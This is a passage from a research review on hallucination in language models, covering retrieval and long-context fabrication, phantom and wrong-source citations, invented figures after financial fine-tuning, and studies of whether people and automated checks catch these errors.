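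Improving the search can have the opposite effect, because a model that receives more relevant text refuses less often. *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mala, Gezici and Giannotti) tested three small open models on 1,200 questions that required combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. Each model answered the questions once with a weaker retriever and once with a stronger one.

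| Model | Retriever | Correct | Hallucinated | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Weaker | 0.3% | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| | Stronger | 9.1% | 30.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | Weaker | 37.8% | 9.3% | 52.9% |
| | Stronger | 49.3% | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Weaker | 37.9% | 13.4% | 48.7% |
| | Stronger | 46.3% | 16.7% | 37.0% |

With the stronger retriever, every model gave more correct answers and more false ones. For every hundred questions, Qwen gave about 11 more correct answers and 7 more false ones. False answers made up about two-fifths of that increase, compared with about one-fifth of Qwen's answers before. On a set of questions about company finances, its correct answers rose from 18.5% to 30%, but its false answers rose more, from 18.5% to 36%.

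The pattern did not hold on questions taken from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with their errors marked, where Qwen's rate of false answers fell slightly, from 8.5% to 7.5%. The study also has no results for the full question sets without retrieval, and larger models may be better at declining to answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the judgments they checked.

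One explanation is that models tend to answer when the retrieved text looks relevant, even if it doesn't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) separates questions by whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer them. When it did not, the models abstained more often, but all of them still gave many false answers. When the text was sufficient, they were right more often, but false answers still usually outnumbered abstentions.

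When the text fell short, the models still answered a large portion of the questions correctly, perhaps by combining partial evidence with what they had learned in training. A system that always refused in these cases would lose those correct answers along with the false ones.

### What happens when the model receives more text

Another way to avoid missing the right document is to supply more documents, but this also gives the model more names and figures that it could mistake for the answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured fabrication at context lengths of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 to 150,000 words.

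Roig created a database of fictional facts and generated documents from it, so every correct answer was known in advance and the models could not rely on memory. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is the share of these trap questions for which a model invented an answer.

At 32,000 tokens, the best of 35 open-weight models fabricated answers to 1.2% of the trap questions, and the median model to about 25%. These are best-case figures, because Roig chose the setting that gave each model its lowest rate. Of the 26 models that he also tested at 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more often at the longer length and seven less often. Individual models varied widely:

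| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | Not tested |

All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had fabrication rates of at least 10%. The models with the five lowest rates at 32,000 tokens weren't tested at that length, so this doesn't show that every model would reach 10%. A lower rate in a longer context isn't always an improvement. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated less when its context grew to 128,000 tokens, but its overall accuracy fell from 54% to 44%.

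*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier paper with the same method, also found a collapse in GLM 4.6, from 10.2% to 78.6%. Its results for Qwen3 Next were very different from Roig's, at 40.9%, 9.6% and 15.2% for the three lengths, so a model's rate at one length can evidently depend heavily on the test. Roig's study also leaves out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its figures don't describe the strongest systems now in use.

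How well a model found facts was a poor predictor of how often it invented them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each answered 90–91% of questions about a single document correctly. But on trap questions, which ask about something the documents don't contain, Llama fabricated answers 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. Someone who tested both models only on answerable questions would think them equally reliable.

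### Are the remaining errors harder to notice?

RAGTruth provides the clearest evidence that errors in grounded answers can be hard to see. Human annotators compared the answers with their sources and marked passages that the sources contradicted or did not support. Researchers have widely used these labels to test automatic detectors. When a later team re-annotated 408 of the answers, the number of marked passages in them rose from 86 to 865.

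Yu and colleagues then re-examined a larger set of 2,675 answers. They found 1.68 times as many answers with errors as the original annotators had, and 3.1 times as many faulty passages. They found at least one error in each of 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. If the new labels are right, the original annotators caught only about 60% of the faulty answers and a third of the faulty passages, even though they could check the answers against the sources.

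The newly marked passages fell mostly into four groups:

| Kind of error | Share of new passages |
|---|---|
| Generalisation beyond the source | 39% |
| Inconsistent number or logic | 25% |
| Inference stated as fact | 18% |
| Detail from the model's prior knowledge | 8% |
| Other | 10% |

In one case, a source reported that an illness had affected 100 people: 95 passengers and 5 crew. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers are in the source, so only someone who checks what each number refers to will notice the mistake. The hypothesis of context-calibrated confabulation predicts this kind of error.

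Some of the increase may reflect a stricter standard rather than better detection of errors. One source described Turkey as the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and a model called it "a common route". Yu and colleagues count this as unsupported, but a reasonable annotator might accept it. Their procedure could also have affected the count. A language model first selected the 1,546 answers where it disagreed with the old labels, and two of the authors reviewed those. They left the other labels unchanged after a check of 70 found more than 98% to be correct.

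More importantly, nobody re-annotated answers written without retrieval in the same way. Those answers might contain just as many errors that the first annotators would have missed. The RAGTruth results therefore show that subtle errors are common in grounded text, but not that grounding made them more common.

Magesh and colleagues come closer to describing a change in kind. They argue that a false claim that cites a real case may be more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the case to find the error. In one of their examples, GPT-4 cited a statutory provision that does not exist, which a search would expose. In another, Westlaw's tool made a wrong-source citation, citing a real Supreme Court decision, Robers v. United States, for the opposite of what the Court had held.

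But Westlaw's tool also invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules, so retrieval did not eliminate the cruder kind of error. The researchers sorted the legal tools' errors by cause, but not GPT-4's, and they did not test which errors practising lawyers would catch. Feldman and colleagues likewise classified the faulty answers that GPT-3.5 wrote when given a CV, but not those it wrote from memory.

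Retrieval software can also make errors harder to check without changing the errors. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model wrote its answer and left out cases marked as bad law. If so, the software left the claims that most needed checking without a source.

The further retrieval lowers the error rate, the less likely subtler errors are to cancel its benefit. In the CV study, hallucinated items fell from 55.35% to 2.04%. By the break-even formula, undetected errors could have increased only if readers had caught more than 96% of the hallucinations before the drop.

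With the stronger retriever in Mala and colleagues' study, Qwen's false answers on the Wikipedia questions rose from 9.3% to 16%. Undetected errors would therefore increase even if the new errors were as easy to spot as the old ones. A reader who used to catch 80% of false answers would have to catch about 88% to keep the number of undetected errors from rising.

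## What do citation checks catch, and what do they miss?

A checker can catch a phantom citation by looking up the cited work, but catching a wrong-source citation requires reading the work and deciding whether it supports the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) ran both checks on citations from AI agents. The agents answered unsolved biomedical questions and had access to ten research databases, including PubMed, an index of medical papers.

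When asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, one agent wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a PubMed number as its source. The PubMed number is valid, but it belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The 91% figure was roughly right, and the agent named the right trial in its text. A program that only checks whether the PubMed number exists would accept this citation, but a reader who opened the link would probably see the mistake from the title.

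### Valid identifiers, wrong papers

Jeong's audit covered 4,863 citations from three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1. Only about 35 of them, or 0.7%, had an identifier that matched no record. (An earlier count was more than ten times as high, because the software had mistaken temporary database failures for missing papers.)

GLM-5.1 then judged each claim against the title and abstract of the real paper cited for it. It rated 37.4% of the papers as supporting their claims, 46.7% as partly supporting them and 15.9% as not supporting them. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which wrote none of the answers, rated 10.6% as not supporting them. By GLM-5.1's ratings, the unsupported share was 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4's citations, 20.2% for Qwen3.6's and 56.7% for GLM-5.1's own, of which there were only 97.

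The two judges, Opus and GLM-5.1, agreed with each other much more than with a human reader. A non-specialist read 50 of the citations, a sample with extra cases that the judges had flagged or disagreed about, and found 6 wrong-source citations. Opus flagged 11 and GLM-5.1 flagged 18. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.755 between the two models, 0.51 between the person and Opus, and 0.29 between the person and GLM-5.1. Both models flagged five of the person's six, so the blatant cases are not in doubt. Where they disagreed with the person, the models may have been too strict, or the person may have accepted papers that were on the right topic but did not establish the claim. Jeong leaves the question to medical experts, who have not yet reviewed the sample.

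Jeong also suggests that wrong-source citations may be more dangerous than phantom ones, because a working link gives the claim authority. This is a hypothesis, because the study included no readers.

A valid identifier is weak evidence that the model found the paper. PubMed numbers its records more or less in sequence, so an invented number in the right range will usually belong to some paper. Numbers in the US registry of clinical trials are much sparser, which may be why most of the nonexistent identifiers that GLM-5.1 gave were trial numbers. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers, for 33 references that did not exist. Of these DOIs, 21 led to real but unrelated articles. Some of the wrong-source citations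 in OpenBioRQ may also be invented numbers that happened to match a record. On the main set of questions, the agents wrote between a fifth and a third of their answers without using any database, so some of their citations must have come from memory.

### What models cite from memory

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten small and mid-sized commercial models without search tools. The prompts asked for either seminal or recent papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and each model answered every prompt three times. Software compared the 69,557 citations with three scholarly databases and scored each match from 0 to 100, based on title, authors and year. Citations that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated, and their share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

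Many of those citations were real. About 58% of the rejected citations scored between 65 and 79, and when a model with web search looked up 75 of these, it found that 71 were real. Accepting all citations in that range lowers the overall rejection rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the rates for individual models to 9–24%. Another 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. The models mostly distorted real papers instead of inventing new ones, as in Niimi's study.

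The rates look too low in another respect, because they appear to include prompts in which the models only had to choose papers from a supplied list. When the models had to name papers themselves, 55.0% of the "seminal" citations and 74.1% of the "recent" ones failed the strict standard. Naser found no citations in 3,030 control answers, but the control prompt told the models not to cite anything. The result is therefore weak evidence for Naser's conclusion that models fabricate citations only when someone asks for citations.

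Existence checks can also leave many citations unresolved. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), the software confirmed 38% of the citations Claude Sonnet gave under the baseline prompt, rejected 16%, and could not resolve the other 46%.

Newer models still invent references when they work without search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Across all models, 55.4% of the responses gave a title that appeared in none of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. The task may have been unusually hard, because in 50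 of the passages the removed reference was to a paper that doesn't exist, so there may have been no obvious paper to name.

A model's partial knowledge of a real paper can mislead a checker. Among the references that led to real papers, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. Typically the model gave the correct first author and made up the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named real papers in about 77% of responses, but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Someone who compared just the title, first author and year would rarely notice these errors.

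### Spotting phantom citations without looking them up

Naser's data show in two ways that a model's invented references can be told from real ones without a database.

The simpler method is to ask several models the same question and compare their citations. Titles that only one model cited matched a database record 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for two models and 95.6% for three or more. Asking one model three times also helped. Citations that appeared in only one attempt matched 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared at least twice. Agreement suggests that a paper is real because invented citations vary. However, if these figures include the prompts with supplied lists, they exaggerate the benefit, since models that pick from the same list of real papers will often agree. Requiring agreement also discards real papers that only one model cites.

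Naser also trained a classifier on 27 features of the citation text, such as title length, number of authors and year. Without looking anything up, it reached an AUC of 0.876, where chance would give 0.5. On models whose citations were not in the training data, the AUC averaged 0.834, although it fell to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. The rejected citations listed fewer authors, and only 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of the confirmed ones.

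The classifier may be partly detecting careless references, since more than half of its "hallucinated" examples were probably real papers with faulty details. Neither method helps with wrong-source citations, because a perfect reference looks the same whether or not the paper is relevant, and several models may well give the same one.

### Are citations more reliable on well-studied topics?

Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders in June 2025, then searched for all 176 references by hand.

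| Disorder | Fabricated references | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

Depression is by far the most heavily researched of the three disorders. GPT-4o invented fewer references about it and made fewer mistakes in the real ones. For binge eating disorder, a narrow review of digital treatments had a higher fabrication rate than a general overview (46% against 17%), but across all three, the difference between narrow and general reviews could have been due to chance. Linardon and colleagues generated only one review per prompt, so a single bad review could have shifted the figures considerably.

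Naser's audit fits the same pattern. The rate was lowest for AI, at 26.6%, and highest for structural engineering, at 50.1%, where much of the literature is behind paywalls. Every model also did worse on recent papers than on seminal ones, which have had more time to accumulate citations.

But a model may be less likely to fabricate about a topic it knows nothing about than about one it knows slightly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models short questions about obscure real papers and artworks, and about invented ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure real ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure paper leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented title leaves none. None of these studies tested whether the remaining errors on familiar topics were harder to notice.

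### Dead links and invented links

Systems with web search usually cite pages by URL. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% were dead and had no archived copy. The researchers counted this second group as invented, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

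The two deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and then write long reports, differed greatly in how often they invented links. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had the highest rate, 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links had worked at some point. For four other OpenAI models with search, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests the models sometimes made up plausible addresses instead of copying them from search results.

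Dead links are easy to fix with a tool that tests each link as the model writes. When Rao and colleagues gave three models such a tool, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool does not read the pages, so a model can pass the test by replacing a dead link with any page that loads. The study did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

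### Whether the cited page supports the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests to the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But according to a language-model judge, the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

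In one example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a report stated that the UK's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the official case page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another report correctly stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a page that had apparently never existed. A citation check would reject both claims, even though the second is true.

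The way search works may explain why some citations match a claim's topic without supporting it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that search by similarity of meaning finds texts that mention the same things as the claim. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" will return papers about X and Y whether they found a benefit, found none, or studied something else.

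When Onweller and colleagues let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 90% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who judged the reports by their links would not have noticed the decline.

However, the scoring method may exaggerate the fall. When a passage had one citation at the end, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, and the judge failed any claim whose support was uncertain. A report that drew on more pages but cited them sparingly would score badly even if its facts were right.

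*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separated unsupported statements from lost citations in three open-source research systems, in which some agents search and take notes and another assembles the final report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the assembling agent. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its material did not support. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the agent had left out a citation, cited only some of the sources it needed, or relied on notes that had no citation. A low support score can therefore result from poor record-keeping as well as false claims. Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest errors, in at most 15% of sentences, compared with 62% for AI-Q's summaries of several documents at once. Human annotators chose the same error label as the automatic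 method in 76% of cases.

An exaggerated claim about a paper is harder to spot than a wrong date. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six AI systems a set of papers and asked whether anyone had already studied a particular question. The systems claimed 38 times that a paper came close to doing so, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. The papers were real and relevant, so finding the errors required comparing the exact question with what each paper did. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones.

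### Does search turn phantom citations into wrong-source ones?

Jeong contrasts the 0.7% rate of invented identifiers in OpenBioRQ with the roughly 54% rate of fake references that *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports for mathematical writing. The models in the mathematics study had no internet access, but the two studies also covered different fields and mostly different models. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the comparison doesn't establish that search replaces invented citations with citations to the wrong source.

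Topaz and colleagues studied the same field as Jeong, but their methods differ too much for a direct comparison. They required a complete reference every time, whereas OpenBioRQ's agents could answer without citing anything, and GLM-5.1 usually did. Topaz and colleagues searched for titles, while Jeong looked up identifiers, and a made-up identifier can be valid by accident. They also did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, so they provide no wrong-source rate for models without search to compare with Jeong's 15.9%.

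Even a perfect comparison could mislead if it reported only each error type's share of the remaining errors. If search eliminated all 30 of a model's phantom citations but none of its 10 wrong-source citations, the wrong-source share of its errors would rise from 25% to 100%, even though search created none of them.

*HalluHard* allows a better comparison, because Fan and colleagues gave the same two models the same set of starting questions about research papers, with web search off and on. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, looked up each cited source and then checked whether its text supported the claim. A claim failed if either test failed, so subtracting the reference failures from all failures gives the share of claims that cited a real source without support:

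| Model | Web search | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| | On | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| | On | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search greatly reduced the number of bad references for both models. The share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them barely changed for GPT-5.2 and halved for Opus. But among the remaining errors, the proportion with a real source rose from 63% to 88% for GPT-5.2 and from 54% to 76% for Opus. These errors are harder to check, and their proportion rose mainly because search removed errors without a real source.

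These totals don't track individual claims. Search may have turned some phantom citations into wrong-source ones while correcting a similar number of other wrong-source citations. The models also wrote different answers with search on, and they often could not open PDFs of papers, which may have kept the unsupported share high. The results without search may be worse than they would be for a model that never learned to search. *ResearchMath-14K* suggests that training with search tools teaches models to cite habitually, so they invent references when the tools are missing. The benefit of search also depends on the field. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's overall failure rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

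A reader who only checks that sources exist will miss unsupported claims that cite real sources. With search on, the share of errors this reader catches falls from 37% to 12% for GPT-5.2 and from 46% to 24% for Opus. Undetected errors do not increase, because the error rate also falls. But for GPT-5.2 they hardly decrease, because nearly all the errors that search removed were ones this reader would have caught.

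## What happens when models are trained on, or given, financial documents?

Finance is a good place to test the hypothesis because its figures follow familiar patterns and can be checked against company filings. It also offers an experiment on training, the form of grounding that the studies of retrieval and citations leave out. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu trained a small open model on financial language and found that it then invented numbers far more often.

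### Training on financial language

Li and Liu fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions, by continuing its training on small, specialised sets of examples. They trained one version on about 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, such as summarising earnings and listing risk factors. They trained another on examples of that kind plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 arithmetic exercises.

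Each version then summarised the same 240 passages, 80 from real annual reports and 160 synthetic. Half of the passages contained absolute figures, such as revenue in dollars. The rest had none, though some gave percentages, so any dollar amount in their summaries was invented.

Software looked for unsupported statements at three levels, which Li and Liu defined by the tool needed to find them. A search for currency markers finds "USD 1.3 billion". To catch a bare "3.3 billion", a program has to extract every number and compare it with the passage. A claim such as "maintained stable debt levels" contains no number at all, so a program has to work out what it implies. The table gives the share of summaries that the software flagged at each level:

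| Model | Currency amount | Amount without a currency | Claim without a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on financial language | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Also trained on questions and arithmetic | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

Fine-tuning raised the error rate most at the level where software detects errors most easily. This contradicts both the idea that familiarity with a field changes only how visible errors are and the expectation that grounding makes errors rarer. If a reader caught 80% of the original model's faulty summaries, then by the break-even formula they would have to catch about 99% of the language-trained model's to miss no more faulty summaries than before.

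The true gap is probably wider than the table shows. Two annotators checked a sample of the summaries and found that six of the software's seven false alarms about currency amounts were in the original model's summaries, which had copied the figures correctly. Most of the original model's 17.9% is also accurate paraphrases, such as "remained stable".

The other two columns are less reliable. The software missed 47% of the bare amounts and 46% of the number-free claims that both annotators had marked. An invented "USD 3.3 billion" could count in both of the first two columns, so the table doesn't separate obvious errors from subtle ones. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the arithmetic-trained model, 98% in its abstract and 90.8% in its tables.

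The three levels describe what a program needs, and nobody measured what readers would notice. A currency marker makes a number easy for software to find, but it gives a person no more reason to doubt "USD 4.31 billion" than "4.31 billion".

### Why fine-tuning led to more invention

Li and Liu argue that the fine-tuned models had learned what a financial summary usually contains and included it even when it wasn't in the passage. Their smaller tests fit this explanation. On a five-point quality scale, training on financial language raised the score for the model's lists of key points from 3.8 to 4.9 but lowered the score for its summaries from 4.7 to 1.6, mainly because the summaries contained invented revenue, cash flow and growth figures.

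Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the problem. A version of the model trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the original model never did. But none of the arithmetic exercises taught it when to leave a number out.

The arithmetic-trained model had seen three and a half times as many examples as the language-trained one, which could have caused the difference. To test this, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial language alone. It invented currency amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 90.8% for the arithmetic-trained model. Li and Liu conclude that the kind of training data mattered, not the quantity.

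This control has a serious flaw. On the synthetic passages, the new version tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it little room to invent anything. Li and Liu acknowledge that this makes 64.6% too low. It must also affect the 26-point gap, which they measure from the 64.6%, although they maintain that it doesn't.

The direct comparison between the two main versions, 82.5% against 90.8%, is safer, although the difference in quantity remains. All of that increase came from passages with absolute figures, where the rate rose from 69.2% to 91.7%, while on passages without them it fell from 96.7% to 90.0%. Arithmetic training may have made the model worse at using figures it was given, but did not make it more likely to fill in missing ones.

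### The same invented figures in unrelated summaries

One passage gave the growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2025 as 142%, with no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The language-trained model produced total revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million. The arithmetic-trained model produced the same revenue, with growth of 11% for the company and 14% for data centres.

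The fine-tuned models used many of these figures repeatedly, whatever the passage was about. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the language-trained model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the arithmetic-trained model's. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% and 80% of their summaries, respectively. The original model produced none of these.

Such figures would look normal in a financial summary but are implausible for Nvidia. The company's revenue that year was about $130 billion, so anyone who follows it would reject $1.3 billion at once. The models reproduced the style of financial writing but not the real data, perhaps because Li and Liu trained them on synthetic examples instead of actual filings. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what happens when a model has been trained on or given the real numbers.

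Li and Liu tested only one small model. They suggest that a larger model might show more restraint after fine-tuning, or might invent revenue that fits the company's industry and size, which would be context-calibrated confabulation.

The repetition also makes these errors easy to find for anyone who can compare many summaries. An auditor who sees operating cash flow of $1,011 million reported for a bank, a retailer and a chipmaker will know that something is wrong. Li and Liu's list of recurring phrases and figures matched 202 of the 218 summaries in which the arithmetic-trained model had invented a currency amount, and only five other summaries.

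The same list would be less useful for the language-trained model, because it matched 236 of that model's 240 summaries, including 37 with no invented currency amount. Li and Liu also drew up the list from the outputs they tested it on. The two models favoured mostly different figures, so a new model would need a new list. A reader with a single summary and no list has nothing to compare it with, and $1,011 million looks like any other cash-flow figure.

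### Research agents that cite their sources

Agents that search for documents have less need to rely on memorised figures. *Deep FinResearch Bench*, by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, tests such agents on writing equity research reports, which advise investors whether to buy a company's shares. Four commercial agents wrote reports on 25 large US companies, following the formats of two professional research firms. A language model split the reports into claims, and other models compared each claim with the page cited for it.

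The researchers put the share of claims that the citations did not support at 10–20%, but their detailed results are often worse:

| Agent | Claim not in the cited page (format A / format B) | Page too general, changeable or inaccessible to check (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2% / 10.8% | 2.9% / 6.1% |
| Gemini | 17.3% / 11.7% | 13.1% / 43.3% |
| Perplexity | 18.5% / 17.2% | 5.9% / 1.7% |
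| Grok | 34.1% / 45.7% | 12.7% / 13.7% |

The checkers could not confirm 55% of the claims in Gemini's format B reports. The agents date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

The first column of figures includes the wrong closing date for the UK investigation into Amazon. This error fits the hypothesis because the regulator, the company and the outcome are all correct. The column also includes true claims with bad citations, such as one about the number of Amazon's shares, so it doesn't measure how many statements were false.

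The cited pages supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones. In format A, the share supported ranged across agents from 50% to 85% for numerical claims and from 62% to 89% for descriptive ones. The unsupported numbers included many details that few investors would know from memory. For Grok and Perplexity, more than 40% of the unsupported numbers were items in the financial statements or results of individual business segments. The researchers don't report how many such figures the agents gave in total, so they may be common among the unsupported numbers only because the agents gave them often.

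Professional analysts' reports are an imperfect baseline. They often lack citations, so a model searched the web for evidence on each claim. For one of the firms, it confirmed 76% of the claims, could not verify 19%, and marked 5% as errors, though some of those came from rounding or conflicting sources.

The possible mistakes it found in the professional reports are as plausible as any model's. One report put the price of Johnson & Johnson's takeover of Momenta Pharmaceuticals at $6 billion, but the announced price was $6.5 billion. Another listed the pharmacy chain CVS's operating income as $14.6 billion, but the company had reported $13.7 billion. An error's plausibility is therefore poor evidence that a model wrote it.

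### Wrong answers with the filing open

A model that has the right document can still give the wrong number. FinQA is a benchmark of questions about company filings, and each question comes with the relevant table and the surrounding text. In *HARDEN*, Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested a method for making benchmarks harder. As part of that work, they ran three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 on 200 FinQA questions. The models wrote short calculation programs, and a script ran the programs and compared the results with the official answers.

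| Model size | Correct, original filing | Correct, harder version | Disagreement among repeated answers, original filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 71.6% | 49.4% | 0.17 |
| 122 billion | 72.4% | 59.6% | 0.14 |
| 397 billion | 73.8% | 60.5% | 0.09 |

For the harder version, the researchers used another model to add the kinds of complications found in real documents, while trying to preserve the evidence for the correct answer. They turned off step-by-step reasoning in the tested models, so the scores understate what those models can do.

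The last column shows how much each model's answers varied when it answered every question ten times, with 0 meaning that all ten answers agreed. The smallest and largest models had nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the largest model's disagreement score was about half that of the smallest. The largest model therefore probably repeated the same wrong answer more often, which would make its errors harder to find by asking again. Some of those repeated answers could be right if the benchmark's official answers contain mistakes. All three models had the same documents, so this is a comparison of model size.

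### Can people in finance tell real cases from invented ones?

Kumaran and colleagues also ran one of the few tests in which people who work in the field judged model-written financial material. They recruited participants with accounting and finance jobs through the online research platform Prolific and showed them 60 cases in the style of FinQA. A third of the cases were genuine, a third were written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and a third by the much older GPT-3.5. Three participants judged each case, and the majority determined whether it counted as realistic.

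| Source of the case | People judged it realistic | Automated check judged it realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine filing | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 0% |

The participants could not tell genuine cases from invented ones. If "unrealistic" counts as a flag, they flagged 40% of the genuine cases, 40% of those by GPT-3.5 and 30% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 20 cases from each source, the difference between 30% and 40% is two cases.

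The automated check, a language model with a list of criteria for realistic filings, rejected all of GPT-3.5's cases and almost none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The older model's cases evidently had flaws that the participants overlooked, while GPT-5.6 Sol's got past both the participants and the check. This gives some support to the idea that better models produce more convincing fabrications, but only for the automated check. The participants already did no better than chance on GPT-3.5's cases, so a newer model could hardly lower their accuracy.

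Judging whether a case looks real is also different from finding a false number in it, which a companion test came closer to measuring. Participants saw an original case, learned that its answer was correct, and then decided whether a highlighted change left the answer intact. Of 40 changed cases, half financial and half biomedical, a majority of participants accepted 39, including 19 of the 20 that the automated check had rejected.

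The participants missed nearly all the changes that the check labeled as errors, though some of those changes may have been harmless. On 21 other financial cases where the researchers agreed on the right label, the check was correct 86% of the time. The researchers recruited participants by job title without testing their expertise, and they suspect that the design of the task also contributed to the low detection rate.

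Neither test shows how well auditors or analysts would find a model's errors in ordinary work. Auditing researchers have long run seeded-error experiments, in which they plant misstatements in a set of accounts and count how many auditors find them. But the classic experiments predate language models, so people wrote the errors. Singh and Pawar planted errors in model-written financial summaries, but used only models and a program to look for them.

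In a direct test, auditors would check summaries that the same model wrote with and without access to the filings. The test would use the model's own errors and count both the errors auditors caught and the correct statements they wrongly flagged. None of the finance studies described here ran such a test.

### What a plausibility review can catch

Auditors use analytical procedures to compare figures with one another and with what they would expect from past results. These procedures work well on errors that make figures inconsistent. Ghani, an accounting manager writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, describes a report on loyalty points that EY Canada recalled in May 2026. Its summary valued the whole market at more than $200 billion, of which 30–50% was unused. A few pages later, the report put the value of the unused points alone at more than $200 billion, a contradiction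 that a reader can see without any outside source.

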